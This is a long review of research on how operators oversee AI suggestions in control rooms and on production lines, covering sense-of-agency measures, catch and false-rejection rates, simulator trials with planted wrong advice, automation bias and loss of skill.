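In two online experiments reported in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) found that ratings and binding did not move in the same direction, although they should if both measure the sense of agency. Participants watched a circle grow and lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but they lost the most if it turned red first. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", a program that stopped the circle on up to 30 percent of trials. The results below leave out trials in which a participant could have stopped the circle but did not. A ratio below 1 means that people judged the gap to be shorter than it was.

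| Condition | Rated control, 1 to 100 | Judged gap ÷ real gap |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: circle stops by itself | 32 | 1.10 |
| Experiment 1: alone | 69 | 0.98 |
| Experiment 1: Bobby can act | 63 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2: alone | 72 | 0.89 |
| Experiment 2: Bobby only watches | 70 | 0.87 |
| Experiment 2: Bobby can act | 62 | 0.84 |

When people had a partner who could act, they said they had less control, but their binding increased, which should mean a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues propose that ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. If so, stronger binding does not show that a person feels more in control in the ordinary sense, which is what the people running a site would want to know.

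The increase in binding is also much less certain than the fall in ratings. Across both experiments, the data were only about three times as likely if Bobby affected binding as if he did not, whereas for the ratings the ratio was more than a thousand. Le and colleagues argue that binding increases only when the partner can act, but in the second experiment binding was not significantly different when Bobby could act than when he only watched.

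The ratings are also an unreliable measure of how much control participants had. Participants felt less in control when Bobby was there, even though they could press the key at any time with or without him and had stopped the circle themselves in these trials. When the circle stopped by itself and they had no control, they still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) ran a more direct test in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. They had 46 students press virtual buttons with a motorised arm, either alone, jointly with another student, or jointly with a computer. The computer picked the button itself and pulled the participant's hand through the movement. On a scale from −3 to +3, rated agency dropped from 2.57 alone to −2.24 with the computer. The average time estimates, which were the measure of binding, did not differ significantly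 between conditions, so they did not reflect the nearly complete loss of control that participants reported.

Among students in this experiment who worked with another student, those who felt they were pressing the button intentionally showed stronger binding. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well a person can predict the movement and its effect.

Other experiments support a similar explanation. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared how people judged time gaps that began with a voluntary movement, a passive movement or an outside event. People judged the gap to be shorter after either kind of movement than after an outside event, but no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019) reports equally strong binding in virtual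 reality with and without an intentional action. However, Le and colleagues cite a replication by Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), *Intentional binding*, as evidence on the other side, so the dispute is not over. Another virtual reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), found no binding.

A measure used to study AI suggestions should, above all, detect whether the person had a choice. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested this with 50 online participants in a simple game. Participants either pressed an arrow key to send a character left or right, or pressed the space bar to have the computer choose at random. In both conditions, the computer then spoke the direction and the character moved. Participants mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction,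 and mostly said that they had not when the computer had picked it. Binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its outcome, did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

Didion and colleagues also conclude that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the character's movement, because they found no binding between the computer's voice and the movement. But they measured the interval from the computer's action to the movement, not from the participant's own keypress, so their test is not enough to support this conclusion.

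Both measures usually concern an action and its effect, whereas an AI suggestion influences the decision before the action. An operator who presses "accept" has caused the valve to close, and may well feel that they did, even if the software made the whole decision. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that research should also measure agency over decisions.

A site trial therefore does not need to measure binding. Asking operators two questions immediately after they act, before they know the outcome, is more useful: to what extent did you decide what to do, and could you have done something else? The answers show how operators experience the system, but not whether objecting to a suggestion would have worked. That experience can still affect whether they object or call for help.

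### Responsibility with AI advice and little time

In the drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues, the 36 cadets and officers worked both with and without AI advice, at both time limits. After each decision they saw the outcome, then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Comparison | Average rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, with AI | 75.2, 69.1 | 6.1 |
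| 15 seconds, 4 seconds | 73.3, 70.8 | 2.4 |

Felt responsibility dropped by about 3 percent of the scale with AI and by just over 1 percent under time pressure. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and participants felt largely responsible in every condition. The only interaction Salatino and colleagues report is that time pressure mattered more in morally difficult scenarios, so the results give no reason to think that AI advice reduces felt responsibility more when time is short.

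The ratings may also miss the people who felt least in control. If a participant did not decide in time, the next trial started automatically, so that decision apparently received no rating. A related study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), also found that people felt less responsible with AI, while an implicit measure of agency rose in morally difficult situations.

These experiments differ greatly from industrial work. The cadets made many decisions about whether to attack, each within seconds and with no real consequences. An operator may spend an hour on one fault, know the plant well and have colleagues to ask.

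### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Operators' responses to wrong suggestions show how much control they actually have. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that operators reject and replace with a correct action in time. The false rejection rate is the share of correct suggestions that operators reject.

catch rate = wrong suggestions rejected and replaced in time / all wrong suggestions

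false rejection rate = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

Rejecting a wrong suggestion is not enough to count as a catch. Suppose operators in a simulator face 20 wrong suggestions:

| What the operator did | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 8 |
| Rejected it, then took another wrong action | 3 |
| Rejected it, then took the right action too late | 2 |
| Rejected it and took the right action in time | 7 |

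The operators rejected 60 percent of the wrong suggestions, but their catch rate is 35 percent. The breakdown also helps decide what to fix. The eight acceptances point to poor checking or to errors that nobody could have seen on the screen. The three wrong replacements suggest that operators noticed a problem but could not diagnose it, and the two late ones suggest that they needed more time.

Before the trial, engineers have to decide which actions count as right. Several may be acceptable, as when an operator could protect a column by cutting either steam or feed. Engineers should judge a suggestion by whether it was sound given the plant's state at the time, since a good action can still turn out badly. They should also record right suggestions that operators accept too late, because neither rate includes them.

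The catch rate and the false rejection rate should be read together. An operator who rejects every suggestion and diagnoses each fault unaided may have a high catch rate, but the false rejection rate will be 100 percent and the tool will be useless. Wrong suggestions are usually too rare in daily work to give a reliable catch rate, so a site has to stage them in a simulator. The results are also relevant to deciding whether the operator or the machine should have the final say.

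### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

Acceptance is much easier to count, because the software records every click. A supplier may present a rate of 97 percent as evidence that operators trust the tool, and a critic may treat the same figure as evidence that they have stopped thinking. Neither follows. The acceptance rate mixes three things together:

acceptance rate = (1 − q)(1 − F) + q(1 − R)

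Here q is the share of suggestions that are wrong, F is the false rejection rate, and R is the share of wrong suggestions that operators reject, whether or not they then find the right action. The next table uses invented numbers for two plants, each with 1,000 suggestions. Operators at plant A check the suggestions carefully, while those at plant B reject a few at random.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
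|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 18 | 3 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 10 | 25 |
| Acceptance rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 2 | 97 |

The two plants have identical acceptance rates, but operators at plant B carry out almost 50 times as many wrong suggestions. If the operators at plant A stopped rejecting wrong suggestions, their acceptance rate would rise to only 99 percent, and a manager might welcome the change.

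A low acceptance rate does not prove that operators are in control. An operator who rejects 30 percent of suggestions at random will reject about 30 percent of the wrong ones without recognising any of them as wrong. To show that operators can tell right suggestions from wrong ones, a site has to find that they reject the wrong ones clearly more often.

### The conditions for effective agency

A low catch rate shows that operators did not correct the software, but it does not show why. Operators can correct the software only if five conditions hold at once.

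| Condition | How it can fail | How a site can check |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can see the problem | The screens at Milford Haven showed a closed valve as open | Pause a simulated fault and ask what is wrong and which readings show it |
| There is an alternative | No single action could save the acetone plant's column in the scenarios where its condenser lost cooling | Have engineers try other responses in the simulator |
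| There is enough time | The fast version of the methanol tank left 12 seconds | Compare the response window with the slowest responses, not only the average |
| The operator has the means to act | The override needs a supervisor's password | Have operators carry out the override from their own desks, with their normal access rights |
| Refusing brings no punishment | Operators must justify every rejection in writing, but no acceptance | Look at what happened to operators after past rejections, including mistaken ones |

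If one condition fails, the others cannot make up for it. All five would hold in only 59 percent of emergencies if each held in 90 percent, independently of the rest. In practice the failures will tend to occur together, because an operator who has less time also sees less and thinks of fewer alternatives.

The list also prevents unfair conclusions about operators. If no action could have saved the plant, the catch rate for that fault is zero whoever is on shift. More training will not raise it, and the site would need earlier detection or different equipment. If operators explain the fault correctly when the simulator pauses but fail when it keeps running, they probably need more time or a display they can check faster.

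Punishment is the hardest condition to test, because refusing advice in a simulator doesn't stop real production. An operator may reject a doubtful suggestion there but accept the same one on a night shift, when refusing could stop a unit and mean having to explain the decision to a manager. The catch rate measured in the simulator would then be too high. Fear of blame after an accident can have the same effect, if operators expect to be blamed more for overruling the software than for following it.

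If managers question operators only about mistaken rejections, they will unintentionally teach them to accept more of the software's advice. The false rejection rate will fall, which looks like progress. The catch rate will probably fall too, but nobody will notice until the software is wrong about something important.

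## Testing operators with wrong advice

A trial in which the software is always right cannot measure how often operators catch its errors. To find out whether operators can correct the software, a site has to make it give wrong advice in a simulator and compare the results with those of operators who face the same faults without AI.

### Eighteen right diagnoses, then a wrong one

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) is a good model for testing operators with wrong advice. In the study, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could block or leak and sensors could fail. For each fault, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the system stable during the minute the repair took.

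One group of 14 had no aid. Three other groups of 14 had software that diagnosed the fault. In one group the software did nothing more, in another it also listed the actions to take, and in the last it carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them.

The software diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours. The aided groups got almost all of these right, compared with 91 percent in the group without an aid, and they were faster. If the trial had stopped there, the software would have been a clear success. On the next fault, the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 aided participants followed it. The researchers had told them the software was not perfect and that they should check it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 participants diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the difficulty of the fault explains few of the errors.

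The students may still have been better off with the software. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the right one, aided students succeeded almost every time when the software was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, they would do better than the unaided group as long as the software was wrong on fewer than about one fault in five. But this calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and one wrong repair can cost a plant more than it gains from many quick ones.

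Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to spot the error, but they spent less time on each reading than the people who did spot it. In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed a wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading, four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the software and followed it anyway. So a record that an operator opened the right readings does not prove that the operator checked the software's suggestion.

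### How to plant the errors

A site can adapt this method to its own plant:

1. Collect realistic errors from the software's test records, known sensor faults and past incidents. Software tends to fail under particular conditions, such as start-up or the days after maintenance, and experienced operators may learn to be careful then. Errors planted at random would take that advantage away.
2. Have engineers confirm that something on the operator's screens contradicts the suggestion, and that a right action is possible within the response window.
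3. Give each fault to some operators with a right suggestion, to others with a planted error, and to others with no AI.
4. Tell operators that the software can be wrong, but not when. Mix the errors in with many right suggestions.
5. Keep the plant running while the operator reads and decides, and show suggestions at the same point as the live system would, since the timing of advice affects overreliance.
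6. Record what the operator did and when, then stop the simulation and ask which readings they relied on.

The catch rate covers only wrong suggestions, so late and missing ones need their own scores.

| Planted error | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The software blames a dirty condenser when the cooling-water supply has failed | Whether the operator rejects it and takes a right action in time |
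| Wrong setting | The software is right to cut steam but recommends a tenth of the cut needed | Whether the operator corrects the number |
| Late suggestion | A correct suggestion arrives when little of the response window is left | Whether the operator acts without waiting for it |
| Missing suggestion | A fault develops and the software shows nothing | How much later the operator notices than operators without AI |

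A trial needs a group without AI, because if those operators also fail on a fault, the site cannot blame the wrong suggestion. This group is easy to leave out, since it uses simulator time and does not test the product. Comparing the groups also shows how much extra time operators need to overrule the software. *Automated decision aids* reports an air traffic task in which people who made the right choice despite wrong advice took longer than people who made the same choice with no aid. Operators will therefore catch more wrong advice in a trial with generous time limits than they can in a real emergency.

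Planted errors also have to be rare. In the same air traffic task, an aid that was right 95 percent of the time influenced people's choices more than one that was right 75 percent of the time. If a site makes every fourth suggestion wrong to save simulator time, it will probably underestimate how readily operators follow a tool that almost never fails.

The first error also changes how people treat later ones. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the software, and half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. A site can therefore test each operator's response to a first error only once. Later errors are still worth testing, but the site should report those results separately.

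A long run of right suggestions may do less than one would expect to make people follow a wrong one. Among the students who had not seen the software fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five right ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be chance, and a two-hour session is weak evidence of how an operator would act after watching a tool succeed for two years.

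### What ten wrong suggestions can show

Suppose a site tests ten operators with one wrong suggestion each, and four of them catch it. The catch rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could be very different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result at 95 percent confidence, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of wrong suggestions and z is 1.96:

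[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.400 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384

= 0.17 to 0.69

The operators might catch one error in six or more than two in three. The range narrows slowly as the trial grows:

| Catches | Wrong suggestions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 17% to 69% |
| 16 | 40 | 26% to 55% |
| 40 | 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 160 | 400 | 35% to 45% |

The table assumes that the results are independent, which is reasonable if each operator sees one error. If ten operators see ten errors each, the results from any one operator will be correlated, because careful operators catch more errors than careless ones. If that correlation is 0.3, the 100 errors carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to 24–59 percent.

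When wrong suggestions are rare, a trial needs many simulator hours to include enough of them. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, including 100 wrong ones takes 2,000 suggestions. At 15 minutes per suggestion, that is 500 hours.

A small trial can disprove a claim much more easily than it can confirm one. If operators caught 90 percent of errors, they would catch four or fewer out of ten in only about one in 7,000 trials, so a site that saw such a result could safely reject the 90 percent claim. A site with 14 operators could show with 95 percent confidence that operators catch more than 80 percent of errors only if all 14 succeeded. Even a team that catches 90 percent would do that less than a quarter of the time. Sites that use the same product could pool their results if they agreed on the same scenarios. A single site should use its trial mainly to find out which errors get through and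 why.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Small numbers also affect a long dispute about the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. Many researchers think a higher degree improves performance more while the machine works and harms it more when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the effect applies to industrial operators, a site whose machine goes from showing diagnoses to carrying out actions should expect better performance in routine work and worse performance when the machine fails.

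The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis, which pooled 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

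| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The correlation for workload fell just short of statistical significance. The harm from breakdowns looked much greater, at −0.90, in studies where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. That figure comes from only two studies, both from the same Berlin research group, which may be too little evidence for designers to limit automation to diagnosis.

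Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results apply to complex work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

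Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. The crews followed realistic procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of software support. During the scenario, they had to respond to a pressure relief valve that stuck open. With more automation, their handling of the stuck valve and their workload did not change significantly, and their situation awareness rose. The researchers concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

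Slides from Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give statistics for what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2002. The gain in awareness had a p-value of 0.05. The slides attribute 30 percent of the variation to the effect, but that figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The overall test implies about 11 percent. With more automation, however, operators reported more difficulty staying in touch with what the procedure was doing (p < 0.01).

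Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, while the software that was supposed to help the operators did not.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
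- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' ratings supported the lumberjack effect, and the researchers gave them too little weight.

The objection about sample size is reasonable, because eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. But the two nuclear researchers later added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They also replied that nobody has a fully validated measure of awareness for process control, and that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. They discounted the ratings because operators may dislike unfamiliar automation. That is possible, but it would be odd to ignore experienced operators who say they are losing track.

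An earlier nuclear experiment described in the slides measured both routine work and failures. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failures. However, the statistics imply that the experiment had only six participants, most of them engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software.

The objection about the valve is the most important one for anyone who has to judge AI suggestions. The nuclear crews dealt with a plant fault using software that gave no wrong advice. Their results are evidence about how operators handle equipment failures with automated procedures, but they cannot show how often operators would follow a wrong diagnosis.

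The meta-analysis has a similar gap. Its figure for performance after a breakdown comes from cases where the automation stopped and people took over by hand. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and grouped it with several other measures.

In the life-support task, students with the most automated version accepted correct diagnoses in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 in the other two aided groups, and skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults. But they did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often. Five of 14 followed it, compared with six of 14 who had only a diagnosis and seven of 14 who also had a list of actions. The researchers would have needed about 180 people in each group to reliably distinguish five in 14 from seven in 14, so they could have missed a real difference.

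Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that did find a difference, among professional pilots dealing with ice building up in flight. One aid told pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the aids were wrong, both led to worse decisions than no aid, and the one that recommended an action did more harm. Such wrong advice is closer to an AI suggestion in a control room than either the stuck valve or a total breakdown, and the result supports the lumberjack effect. But this is a single experiment in another industry, so a site that plans to automate more should test wrong suggestions at both the old and the new degree of automation.

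### What counts as a failure

In 2024, the two nuclear researchers proposed a classification of automation failures, which drew 15 commentaries. The classification distinguishes between automation that loses power, contains faulty logic, acts on a bad sensor reading, works as designed but in conditions its designers never planned for, or switches to a mode that the operator does not know about. A further group covers human and organisational problems, such as poor training or someone turning the automation off by accident.

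Some commentators wanted a broader definition of failure that included more of the organisation's role. The two researchers replied that a definition covering every bad outcome would be too vague to test. They also resisted calling every unexpected behaviour a failure. But many on both sides agreed that experiments use too narrow a range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez, for example, reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two that tested automation that worked as designed but in unsuitable conditions or on bad information.

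This kind of failure matters particularly for AI suggestions, because the software can appear to work normally. If a flow sensor sticks, the software may produce a confident, well-explained diagnosis from a false reading. A site that tests only what happens when the screen goes blank would miss this. It should also introduce a sensor fault that misleads the software, while leaving a second instrument that reads correctly. If no second instrument exists, the trial has found a problem that training cannot fix.

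### Expertise and time pressure

Studies of professionals who receive imperfect AI advice under time pressure are rare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is one such study, with 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them qualified pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model, about half of which were highly accurate. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

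To measure reliance, the researchers took the size of the change from the first estimate to the final one. They divided it by the sum of that change and the distance that remained between the final estimate and the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which gives a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017).

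That fits the idea that people rely on AI more when they have less time, but the measure counts any change in an estimate, even one away from the AI's. If the pathologist in the example had settled on 10 percent, the score would still be 0.25. People in a hurry probably give less consistent estimates, which would raise the score even if they ignored the AI. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much estimates change anyway.

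Time pressure did not increase how often people gave up a right judgement for a wrong one. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The researchers call this 7 percent the rate of automation bias, but the 280 include all the images where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher.

These mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance. More experienced staff relied less on the AI, which is encouraging for control rooms with many veterans but does not prove that experienced staff are better at telling good advice from bad.

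In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) report that experts kept checking their surroundings while novices relied more passively on a language model. The 13 participants came from a university and played a rescue game on a grid. The researchers divided them into experts and novices by their scores on tests of attention and visual search, so an expert did not have to be a rescuer.

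With the language model, players earned more points and saved more victims per step, but did not save significantly more victims overall. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the victims' health, which the game hid unless players asked for help.

Eye tracking showed that both groups looked less at the game when they had the model. The drop, apparently in the share of viewing time, was 0.18 for novices and about 0.07 for experts. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret the experts' pattern as verification. However, the life-support experiments found that people can look at every relevant reading and still miss the contradiction. Oveisi and Manjunatha left tests of wrong advice to future work, so nobody knows whether their experts would have caught more errors.

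### Override logs

The results of a simulator trial reflect the operators and software at the time of the trial. Software updates, staff changes and operators' growing familiarity with the system can change how often they catch wrong advice, so the site has to keep collecting evidence after installation.

Many sites will start with an override log, which records each time an operator rejects or changes a suggestion. This is cheap and useful, but it misses the most dangerous cases, in which an operator accepts a wrong suggestion. The log should include every suggestion, along with the software version, the readings at the time, the operator's response and how long the operator took to respond. If the site asks operators for their reasons, it should do so after some acceptances as well as after rejections.

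Engineers can check a random sample of accepted suggestions for errors. Suppose operators accepted 970 suggestions in a year and ten of those were wrong. A random sample of 100 has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. Engineers should therefore also review every accepted suggestion that an operator later reversed or that an unexpected alarm followed. The random sample is still necessary because some wrong suggestions do no visible harm the first time operators accept them.

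Using the log to pick out operators who accept suggestions too quickly calls for caution, because routine acceptance times may reveal little about who will catch a mistake. In the life-support experiment, while the software was right, students who later missed its error spent about as long on each reading as students who later caught it. The two groups' times differed only when the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

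The log is more valuable as a source of new test cases. When engineers find a wrong suggestion from live operation, they can recreate it in the simulator and see how other operators respond. After a software update, the site can repeat a few of these cases before relying on the old results.

### Practice and loss of skill

Operators who rarely work without AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Manzey and colleagues tested for this by removing the software for the last 40 minutes of their first experiment. All the aided groups diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start, so two hours with automatic diagnoses had not harmed that skill.

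The results for stabilising the system were different. Students who had kept doing this by hand were much better at it than at the start, while those whose software had done it for them were slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two groups that had worked by hand.

The researchers interpret this as a sign of skill loss, but the students were beginners who had trained for only a few hours. Most of the gap arose because the other groups improved, so it looks more like missed practice than the loss of an established skill. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could be larger in real workplaces, where such effects develop over months and years. An experienced operator may keep a skill for a long time, while someone who joins after the software arrives may never acquire it.

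Operators should therefore practise the tasks that the software has taken over. If it only suggests a diagnosis, they need to practise diagnosing faults without it. If it also carries out the response, they need to practise controlling the plant by hand. They also need sessions in which the software is running but wrong, because practising without it does not teach them to question it when it is running. Seeing one failure greatly reduced the students' errors at the next, but both failures happened within a single session. How often operators need a reminder is unknown.

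To detect a loss of skill, a site needs a record of how operators performed before it installed the software. It can test them on simulated faults without AI, then repeat the test every year with different faults of similar difficulty. New operators have no earlier score, so the site should compare them with how their colleagues scored at the same stage of training before the software arrived.

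## Applying the same steps on a production line

A control-room operator may go weeks without a serious fault, while a production-line operator may judge a thousand products in one shift. The products keep arriving whether or not the operator has decided about the last one. Most mistakes lead to scrap, rework or a short stoppage, but some injure people. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* describes how a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water bottling company, even though the vehicles had sensors meant to stop them for anyone in their path. Line operators also tend to have less formal authority than control-room operators. They can often reject a part, but someone else usually sets the line speed and job order.

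### Ten seconds to check

Cycle time is the time a station has for each unit before the next one arrives. Suppose it is 30 seconds, and the operator needs 20 seconds to pick up the part, do the assembly work and pass it on. That leaves 10 seconds to read an AI suggestion, look at the part and decide.

If an operator has 30 seconds per unit and handling takes 20, 10 seconds are left for reading and checking the advice. If that takes eight seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two, the operator runs over on 16 percent of units. Suppose a manager then cuts the cycle by 10 percent, to 27 seconds. Handling still takes 20, so the time for checking falls by 30 percent, to seven seconds, and the operator runs over on 69 percent of units. Most people in that position would probably stop checking properly.

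These numbers are invented, but real cycles can be shorter. At a snowshoe factory observed for *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024), each worker spent about 20 seconds fitting a component and checking for earlier workers' mistakes.

Repetition makes operators' performance easier to measure. A 30-second cycle produces 960 units in an eight-hour shift. If the AI is wrong on 2 percent of them, a site sees 100 wrong suggestions in just over five shifts, whereas the control-room example needed 500 simulator hours. Someone still has to inspect the products again to find out which suggestions were wrong.

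### Advice on faults, settings and schedules

Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, studied only three operators using AI advice for a car manufacturer's press line. Each worked through four machine faults on a simulated control panel with two displays. One showed warnings and error codes, and the other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended action. Apak reports steadier trust and better situation awareness with the fuller display, but gives no scores and does not list situation awareness among the measures. The operators saw the same faults with both displays, so they may have remembered the answers.

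According to the abstract, more automation lowered cognitive load and made operators worse at handling unusual situations. The experiment could not have shown this, because both displays used AI and differed only in how much explanation they gave. The paper's conceptual comparison also contradicts the claim about load, since it lists a higher load with ordinary AI support than with manual work.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave a much larger sample of 134 industrial decision-makers either a chat assistant or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing complexity. People with the chat assistant reported a lower load and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder, and neither tool was consistently more accurate. The tasks used static data, as in planning work. An operator with ten seconds to spare can hardly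 type a question, so a chat assistant is more useful for planning or between production runs.

The closest measured case of people handling wrong scheduling advice comes from a hospital. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), nurses managed a simulated labour ward with recommendations from software. They accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 poor ones. The false rejection rate was therefore 12 percent, and the catch rate was at most 88 percent because the nurses' own choices may not always have been better. But half the advice was poor, so the nurses had far more reason to check it than users of a reliable factory scheduler would.

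A schedule can also be wrong because the software optimizes for the wrong goal. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) presents software that assigns orders and workers to production lines. Experts who tried it pointed out that finishing an order early can be a disadvantage because the factory has to store the goods until shipment. An operator who sees only the next job cannot notice this kind of error.

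People also reject good advice because it gives them more work. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) reports a field experiment with workers who chose the products for drinks machines in Japan. Although they had incentives to raise sales, they were unwilling to follow an algorithm's advice, mainly because of the extra work. A manager who saw only the rejections might think the workers distrusted the algorithm. On a production line, if a new machine setting takes 15 seconds to enter, an operator who has only 10 seconds will skip it, however good it is.

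### Inspecting products with AI

The best evidence on checking AI at production-line speed comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) studied 48 employees who each inspected 200 images of circuit boards in 35 minutes, about ten seconds per image. The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. One group saw only the score, and the other also saw a heatmap that highlighted the suspicious part of the board.

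Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong scores, compared with 86.4 percent for workers with the score alone. A board can only pass or fail, so overruling a wrong score always gives the right answer, and these figures are catch rates. However, the reported accuracy implies that the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Converting the percentages into boards shows where the errors came from:

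| | Defective boards passed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with score (average) | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Workers with score and heatmap (average) | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Workers with only the score did worse than the AI alone, mostly because they overruled it when it was right. Workers with heatmaps caught nearly all of the AI's errors, but they also passed about two defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. Compared with the AI alone, they rejected fewer good boards but passed as many defective ones.

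Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmap did not slow them down. But the main analysis leaves out six of the 56 workers who started the experiment because they did not finish in time, and those six matter most on a real line. Defects were also more common than in normal work, which may have kept people alert. There was no group without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether AI improved inspection. It compared accuracy and speed but not workload or stress.

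Senoner and colleagues say their findings generalise because overall accuracy was also better with heatmaps in a second experiment, with 113 radiologists. But the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's errors with heatmaps (51 percent) than without (58 percent). A factory worker can see at a glance whether a highlighted component is missing, but a shadow on a lung is harder to judge, so the heatmap may simply have made the AI more persuasive to the radiologists.

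*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on a live line at a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood, and the AI marks possible defects on a screen and sounds an alert. The operator decides whether to accept the hood. Inspection time fell from 82 to 61 seconds per hood, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. Operators reported lower mental demand (p = 0.005), but the drop in time pressure was not significant (p = 0.077).

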